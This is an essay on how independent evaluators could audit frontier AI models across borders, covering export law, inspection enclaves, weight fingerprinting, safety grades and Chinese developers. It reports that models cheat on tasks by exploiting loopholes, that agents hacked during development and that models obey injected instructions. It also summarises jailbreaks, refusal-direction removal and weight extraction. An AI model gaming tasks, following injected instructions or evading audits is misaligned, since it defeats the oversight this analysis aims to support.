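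However, this test excluded tools that alter activations, which are best suited to finding causes. Explaining a visible mistake is also a different task from discovering a concealed objective. Auditors remain largely untested on hidden objectives that arise naturally, because researchers would have to find some before they could measure how often auditors miss them.

### What the London evaluator could use

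The black-box methods would be the easiest to use abroad. They don't depend on how a model works internally, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, so the London evaluator could run the same routine on Heron and on a Chinese rival. The evaluator would still need the developers' help to make its tests realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an auditing agent the instructions, software tools and code from real use of a model. Its tests then became harder to distinguish from real use, and their realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. An outsider without such material is more likely to produce tests that Heron can identify as tests.

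Training data would be the most valuable addition if Marks's game is a good guide, but it may also be the hardest to obtain because it can contain trade secrets, copyrighted work and private conversations. The developer could let the evaluator search the data without handing it over, but the evaluator would then have to trust that the results were complete. A search would also find nothing if no particular data caused the fault.

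White-box tools need computing power as well as access. Building a natural language autoencoder for Heron would require training two more copies of a language model, and the finished tool writes hundreds of words or word fragments about every activation it reads. A non-profit would probably have to use one that Heron's developer had built. It could check the tool by asking a third party to plant faults in a copy of Heron, but the developer would have to allow that too.

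Few people can do this work, and most of the experience with frontier models is inside the companies that build them. Bowman's two-hour success depended on having done the job before, with a system that had already generated thousands of conversations. AI agents could make up for some of the shortage, but a person would still have to read the worst transcripts.

Blind games could help foreign buyers decide which evaluators to trust. Sheshadri and colleagues have published their models and their agent, so a new evaluator can practise without a developer's permission. An accreditor could then test each evaluator on a fresh set of models, some of them without faults, and publish how many faults the evaluator found and how many it reported wrongly. The Estonian hospital would learn more from those two numbers than from a certificate stating that the evaluator follows its written procedures.

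## Inspecting a model held in another country

A government can stop an evaluator even if the evaluator has the right tools and the developer's permission. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers worldwide because an American export order barred it from letting foreigners use them.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

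The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows Commerce to require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person. According to News Times (2026), the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

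The order made no exception for evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped to attack Fable's safeguards before its launch, but the order barred their foreign staff from any further testing. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries.

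The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor, and later said that every other model it tested could write the same exploit. An independent evaluator could have helped to settle the dispute, but a foreign one would have needed a licence.

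Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but Fable stayed blocked. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic also promised to report malicious activity and to cooperate on protocols for future models. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change, according to DW. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but no court appears to have decided whether the order was lawful.

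In September the White House got a similar result without an order. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's institute until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which cites Politico. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. By 12 October the White House had reversed its position after Britain's AI minister lobbied against it, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The minister then said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A non-profit in London would have no minister to lobby for it, and nobody would have to disclose a request to exclude it.

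### When looking counts as exporting

American law can treat showing technology to a foreigner as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains this "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Letting someone inspect an item can count as a release if the inspection reveals the technology. A brief look or unused access isn't necessarily a release.

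Suppose Commerce put Heron's weights under an order like the one in June, and the London evaluator asked to examine them. Sending the file to London would clearly be an export. If the team flew to California instead, opening the file for them there would probably be a deemed export, because the weights are the technology itself. Commerce could also treat members of the team differently, since showing the weights to a British researcher would count as an export to Britain, and showing them to her Chinese colleague as an export to China.

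The evaluator could set up an American company staffed by US citizens and permanent residents. These staff could inspect Heron without a licence, but they would need one to send London any findings that revealed the technology. The London office might therefore receive a conclusion it could not check.

Asking Heron questions from London is legally different, because the team never sees the weights. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export if the technology itself stays where it is. The June order treated remote use as an export anyway. The government could argue that a foreign laboratory can use a model's answers to train a copy of it, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version.

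Congress seems to have doubted that Commerce had this power. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to give Commerce authority over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), though the bill still needed Senate approval. In November the administration issued rules on remote access to advanced chips, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Those rules are about training models in China, but they show the government is willing to regulate remote use.

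A remote white-box test is harder to classify. If the London team sends a patching experiment to California and the developer runs it and returns only a score of 0.80, that score reveals almost nothing about how Heron works. Thousands of activations, however, might reveal enough to count as technology. Heron's answers could also count. Rozenshtein points out that the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes instructions for a cyberattack. An evaluator who tests whether Heron can hack is trying to get it to produce such instructions.

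For now the evaluator probably needs no licence, because Commerce has lifted the June order and in May 2025 dropped a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful models. But Commerce could send a new letter that takes effect the same afternoon. Heron's developer could ask Commerce in advance for a licence that names the evaluator and its staff. The exemptions of 26 June show that Commerce can write one.

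### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The United States has also been denied access to records held abroad. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has to inspect every firm that audits companies listed in America, including foreign firms. More than 200 Chinese companies sold shares there, but for over a decade China wouldn't let the board inspect their auditors' working papers, which record what an auditor checked and why it approved the accounts. China cited its sovereignty and the protection of state secrets. From March 2020, its securities law barred anyone from giving such files to a foreign regulator without permission.

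Milder measures had achieved little. A 2013 agreement let the board request papers for particular investigations but not for regular inspections. In 2015 the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting firms paid $500,000 each to settle an American case over withheld papers. The firms couldn't obey both governments, and Chinese officials could punish them more severely.

In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that it had invented hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. The Act barred a company's shares from trading in the United States if the PCAOB couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row.

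In August 2022, China signed an agreement that let the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board choose which firms and audits to inspect, read the complete files and interview staff. More than 30 of the board's employees spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In seven of the eight, they found that the auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for their opinion.

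The threat of delisting seems to have worked where fines and negotiation hadn't. It put pressure on the Chinese companies, which wanted American investors and could lobby their own government. China's weak economy in 2022 also helped, because it made foreign capital especially welcome. It helped too that two weeks before the signing, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York exchange, which removed some of the most sensitive files from the dispute.

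For AI the nearest equivalent is access to customers. If Washington refused to let a European evaluator see Heron, the European Commission could threaten to restrict the model's sale, which would give the developer a good reason to lobby Washington. Australia could make the same threat, but its market is much smaller, and a private evaluator couldn't make it. The PCAOB is a private body too, and it got to see the files only after Congress made access to the American stock market conditional on inspection.

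The threat would also be harder to carry out. Investors in a delisted Chinese company could often exchange their shares for ones traded in Hong Kong, whereas a hospital that lost Heron might have no equal substitute. The 2020 law allowed three years before delisting, and after that long Heron would probably no longer be a frontier model. Inspecting a model could also allow it to be copied, a risk that doesn't arise when an American inspector reads a company's audit file.

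### Chinese data, trade secrets and stolen weights

If the London evaluator wanted to compare Heron with a Chinese model, it would also have to comply with Chinese law. Companies must pass a government security assessment before they send "important data", or personal data about very large numbers of people, out of China. A separate provision bars them from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval. That provision might not apply to a private evaluator, but it probably would if the evaluator were collecting evidence for a European regulator.

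Chinese regulators treat data stored in China as sent abroad if someone outside the country can query or download it. A remote connection might therefore avoid American export law but not Chinese data law. It isn't clear whether officials would classify a model's weights or safety records as "important data". These legal issues don't matter if the developer has published the weights.

A developer also has its own reasons to refuse. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Showing Heron's design to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement doesn't forfeit that protection, but the evaluator's other clients are likely to be the developer's competitors, and its staff will remember what they saw. If someone leaks the design in London, the developer may win damages in a British court but still lose the secret.

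Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief could run Heron without paying to train it, strip out its safeguards and sell copies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of giving outsiders access to models, from theft of the model to passwords that still work after the evaluation ends. According to the paper, developers restrict access because nobody has agreed on how to manage these risks, and evaluators then can't do their job properly. Google, which has an interest in how much access developers must give, supported the project, but evaluators and government specialists also took part.

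Even limited access can reveal part of a model. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover the final layer, a tiny part of the whole, from each of two older OpenAI models. They used only the public interface, which returned probabilities alongside its answers. An evaluator with white-box access would normally see much more, so a developer has reason to control what information leaves a test as well as who runs it.

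### Testing the weights where they are

The simplest solution is to inspect the model on the developer's premises. The developer loads Heron onto a computer with no outside connection, in a room where its staff can watch the evaluators and check their notes before they leave. The evaluators can test how this copy behaves, but they have to trust that it is the same model customers use.

Britain had this problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where British staff with security clearance examined its code. In 2018 and 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that the staff couldn't confirm that British networks were running the code they had examined.

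Most of the cost of on-site inspection is skilled staff. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit with some access to a model's internals would cost $1 million or more. Outside teams at Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that inspectors can work on the premises with the largest models, but METR's terms at Anthropic exclude the models' design. Export law still applies to on-site inspection, because foreigners in the room could see the technology.

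A remote interface lets evaluators send a test to the developer instead of travelling. Suppose the London team wants to know which components make Heron refuse questions about pathogens. It writes the patching experiment as a program and submits it to the developer, who checks that the program doesn't copy the weights, runs it on its own computers and sends back the scores. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service based at Northeastern University, already does something similar with open-weight models of up to 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). A $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation pays for the service, so researchers don't have to buy the hardware.

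A cap on the amount of data that leaves would make theft much harder. Suppose Heron has a trillion parameters of one byte each, and the interface can send out 100 megabytes a day. Stealing the whole file would take

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{8}\ \text{bytes per day}} = 10{,}000\ \text{days},$$

or about 27 years. The cap would also restrict honest work. If Heron has 100 layers and each one produces 16,384 two-byte numbers for every token, a prompt of 1,000 tokens generates about 3.3 gigabytes of activations, which would take 33 days to send. The London team would have to analyse them in California and bring home only the results. It would also have to trust the developer to run the right program on the right model and report the scores honestly.

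A secure enclave removes the need for some of that trust. It is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The developer and the evaluator first agree on a test program. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Both sides check the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed results. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train Heron on them.

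The signature proves that a particular program ran on a genuine chip, but both sides must still trust the manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 researchers extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, which let them forge such signatures. If the enclave is in California, the developer could do the same. If it is in London, the evaluator could try to steal the weights, and American law might treat sending them there as an export even though they were encrypted. A guarded site run by someone both sides trust would reduce the risk, much as Hong Kong gave the American inspectors somewhere to read the Chinese files.

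In a 2024 benchmark on Nvidia's H100 chip, Zhu and colleagues found that enclaves slowed typical queries by less than 7%, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. Cloud companies have since offered larger open-weight models in enclaves. Evaluations in enclaves have been smaller in scale. Anthropic and Britain's institute tested an enclave with the non-profit OpenMined, but they used GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, as a stand-in.

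### Whether customers get the model that passed

Huawei's inspectors could have used a cryptographic commitment. Heron's developer would run the model's weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The London evaluator would compute the same string during its audit and publish it. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, but changing a single weight would produce a different string. An enclave that serves Heron to the Australian bank could then sign a statement that the model it has loaded produces the published string.

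The commitment would have to cover Heron's filters and standing instructions as well as the weights, so the evaluator would need to fingerprint all three. A fingerprint of the model that Fable and Mythos share wouldn't distinguish the public version from the restricted one. The filter that Anthropic added in June also changed Fable's behavior without necessarily changing its weights.

A zero-knowledge proof does the same job without a trusted chip. The developer publishes the commitment, runs Heron on a question and produces a mathematical proof that the answer came from the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. The customer has to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it, but the proof does not show whether the answer is safe.

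These proofs are still far too slow for everyday use. In 2024 the system zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, while the run alone takes about a second. That model is among the largest with a reported full proof. If the time grew in proportion to size, a proof for a trillion-parameter Heron would take about 19 hours on similar hardware. An auditor could ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen answers, provided the developer had committed to its answers before learning which ones the auditor would pick.

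A statistical check costs much less. The evaluator saves a large sample of Heron's answers during the audit, later puts the same questions to the public service, and tests whether the two sets could plausibly come from the same model. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin used this method on 31 commercial services advertised as running Meta's Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. Eleven gave answers measurably different from the original models' answers. The London evaluator could run this check from its own office with black-box access, but the check would miss a change that affects only rare requests, such as a secret phrase that switches off the safeguards.

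These methods all work better against a careless or mildly dishonest company than against a government. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of overseeing models in use. It finds commercial technology for fifteen of them, but none that is adequate against a highly capable state running the model. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven he checked. An enclave in California and regular statistical checks might therefore satisfy Estonia or Australia, but not China, which would suspect the American government of helping the developer to cheat.

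## Developers that have not agreed to oversight

A private body can't enforce a contract against a developer that never signed one. SAFA's three founders are American, as are the six companies that signed the White House accord, so neither arrangement covers DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other Chinese developer. An outsider can still publish an assessment of such a company, test any model it releases, and hope customers or governments act on the results.

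### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Since 2024 it has published grades for leading developers, whether or not they cooperate. The stated aim is "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards" (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

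Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The reviewers include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The index has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI), governance, and information sharing.

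The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from system cards, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions. Reviewers then graded the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score out of 4.3.

| Company | Country | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Answered the survey |
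|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | US | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | US | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | China | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

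The letters exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and one passage of the index gives it a C+ anyway.

The Chinese companies did worst where reviewers had to rely on what a company publishes. All three got an F for risk assessment, and none has published a safety framework. They did better on current harms, where much of the evidence comes from tests of the models. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C− there, ahead of Meta with a D− and xAI with an F.

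A low grade can therefore mean that a company is careless or only that it is secretive. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell which, and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Its staff explained Chinese regulation to the reviewers so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by Western habits of disclosure. But the index gives Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word, which suggests that the reviewers knew little about how the companies differ.

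Mistral objected that the method doesn't suit a developer of open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for some indicators, since a company can't monitor how people use a model they run themselves, but it doesn't excuse Mistral's lack of a safety framework. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

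The institute's campaigning is a more awkward problem. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reject the ban and still test its models well. These two indicators, out of 37, probably don't affect the ranking much, but they give a company with a bad grade an easy reason to dismiss it.

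It is hard to show that the grades have changed any company's conduct. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place after publishing a fuller safety framework, but it was also facing legal deadlines in the EU and some American states. The grades are more likely to have influenced whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its policy, and Anthropic has since published its own. However, legal pressure may also have contributed here, since California began requiring large developers to have internal reporting channels in January 2026.

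Other changes were for the worse. xAI did not answer the survey, though it had answered the previous one. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey, and its grade still fell, which probably gave Alibaba and DeepSeek little encouragement to take part.

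### Models that anyone can test

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so evaluators don't need the developers' cooperation to test them. The London evaluator could download a Chinese rival to Heron, run patching experiments on it and publish whatever it found. The Estonian hospital could check that its copy has the same fingerprint as the one the evaluator tested.

The evaluator would still lack the training data, the developer's records and any model the developer hasn't released. Robert Trager, another of the index's reviewers, wrote in Foreign Affairs in December 2026 that the Chinese company Tencent was among the developers that had discovered hacking by their own agents. An evaluator could not discover an incident like that by downloading the finished model.

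CAISI, the US government's testing body, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, one of the models, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

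The commerce secretary, whose department runs CAISI, used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A Chinese reader could reasonably suspect that the testers chose their comparisons to support that argument. But anyone who doubts the results can download the models and repeat the tests, so the evaluator's independence matters less than it does for a closed model.

Private companies test newer open models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the start-up Gray Swan measured how often models cheat by exploiting loopholes in a task. Open-weight models from Nvidia and from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is also closed, cheated 62.8% of the time. In a separate test, attackers hid malicious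 instructions in material the models had to process. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an American open model, was the most vulnerable, and attackers compromised it 94.3% of the time.

Gray Swan pays for these public evaluations itself, but it has ties to two of the developers it tests. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's model came first in the cheating test. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 new benchmarks, but still did badly. OpenAI's result isn't necessarily wrong, but other evaluators should repeat the tests, which they can do most thoroughly for the open models.

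### What publication makes impossible

The weights that help an honest evaluator also help people who want to remove a model's safeguards. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models and found that a single direction in each model's activations largely controlled whether it refused a request. When they erased that direction, the models answered harmful requests and lost little of their general ability. A criminal who had the Chinese rival's weights could do the same, and the developer could not recall the criminal's copy.

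A developer that does agree to oversight can promise less for an open model than for a closed one. It can test the model before publishing it, delay publication, or try to remove dangerous knowledge during training. After publication it can release a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch. For the most dangerous capabilities, an evaluator would have to test the model with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them.

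Open models are also close behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The *International AI Safety Report* put the gap at less than a year in early 2026. Both estimates predate Mythos and the other leading models of mid-2026, so the gap may have changed. If it is still under a year, the best open models count as frontier models by Brundage and colleagues' definition, and a dangerous ability that evaluators find in Heron could appear in a downloadable model within months.

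The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* notes that Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, out of reach of any system that governs only Western developers. A private certifier could partly address this by checking the companies that host the models. If a European cloud company sold access to a Chinese model, the certifier could inspect the company's filters, monitoring and security under an ordinary contract. A hospital that bought the service would benefit, but people could still run the model at home without certification.

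### Chinese promises and possible partners

Chinese developers have also made safety promises. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, along with the leading American companies. The signatories promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by February 2025. More than a year after that deadline, the index found that Z.ai still had no such framework.

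In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed commitments drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses and be more open about what the models can do. A research academy under China's industry ministry helps lead the alliance, so the alliance is closer to the state than SAFA would be. One reviewer for the index dismissed the commitments of developers without a framework as "generic".

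The Chinese state has more power over these companies than any alliance does, but that power is spread among many agencies. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, some of the agencies lack technical skills, while many of the best specialists work at private research institutes that can't demand access to a company's most advanced models. The government has sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing such models.

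Those institutes are the most natural partners for a foreign evaluator. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, published a framework for managing frontier risks with the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in July 2025. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so a European evaluator would recognise most of the subjects. Zeng's institute in Beijing is another possible partner, and he already works with foreign specialists on the index.

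Concordia and the London evaluator could agree on a set of tests and each run them on models from both countries. The London evaluator could download the Chinese rival to check Concordia's results on it, but Concordia couldn't check the evaluator's white-box results on Heron, because American officials would probably object to giving a Chinese organisation access to the weights. The partners could still compare methods on open models. Neither could make a Chinese developer act on a bad result, though Concordia may know which officials to tell.

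### Making access to markets conditional

In October 2026, Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed that middle powers make market access conditional on testing and audits, which would put this kind of pressure on developers. According to a summary by PYMNTS, these powers include the EU's members, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa. The countries would also share test facilities and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr hope to have an agenda ready for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

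DeepSeek has already faced this kind of pressure over privacy. In January 2025 the company told Italy's data protection authority that European law didn't apply to it, and the authority blocked its app. In February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of the app in South Korea at the regulator's request. It then revised its privacy policy and restored the app there in April. Access to one medium-sized market was enough to get DeepSeek to make a fairly small concession, but an independent audit would be more expensive and expose more of its secrets. People in both countries could download the model weights throughout.

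Like the EU's fines, the condition would work best on companies that earn money where it applies. Heron's developer and Alibaba, which sells cloud services abroad, would have a lot to lose, while a company that gives its model away would lose less.

Only states can make market access conditional on oversight, as Congress did to get American inspectors into Hong Kong. The Future of Life Institute can give DeepSeek an F, and SAFA could refuse to accredit DeepSeek's auditor, but neither can bar the company from a market. Private buyers could agree to refuse unaudited models, but each would be tempted to break the agreement if the unaudited model was cheaper, and competition law might forbid such an agreement.

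Size is the coalition's main advantage. The EU and the five other countries named above have roughly 28% of the world's economic output and 29% of its people. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a more ambitious agreement that would take effect once its members had 20% of each. Without India, LaForge and Orr's coalition would have about 25% of output but only about 11% of the people.

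India's participation is far from certain. In September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the European Union called for mandatory testing, outside review and incident reporting between governments, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries. India, the United States, China and Britain did not sign. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as only a call to action.

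Sceptics doubt that middle powers have much leverage. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht urges safety advocates in these countries to focus on national interests instead of global governance. At a June meeting in Ottawa, reported in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, a policy adviser said that nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, and took this as a reason to build a coalition. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* adds that no middle power can match the United States or China in every part of the AI industry, so these countries will keep depending on foreign suppliers.

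These objections are stronger against a pause than against an audit requirement. Canada can decide which models its hospitals buy, even though it can't stop a laboratory in California from training one. A threat to refuse unaudited models is believable only if the hospitals have an alternative, and an audited open model might be one. Each member would be tempted to let in an unaudited model that its neighbours had refused, so the coalition would need a common rule and a penalty for breaking it. Trager proposes an international standards body for AI, modelled on those in finance, which could write the rule.

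Private evaluators could then do much of the testing. A Chinese developer might more readily accept a team appointed by Brazil or Singapore than one from California. For open models, the coalition could put the legal duty on companies that host them or build products with them, since those companies are within its members' jurisdiction. The Estonian hospital would then have to use a tested copy with its safeguards in place, but a criminal in another country could still use a copy without them.
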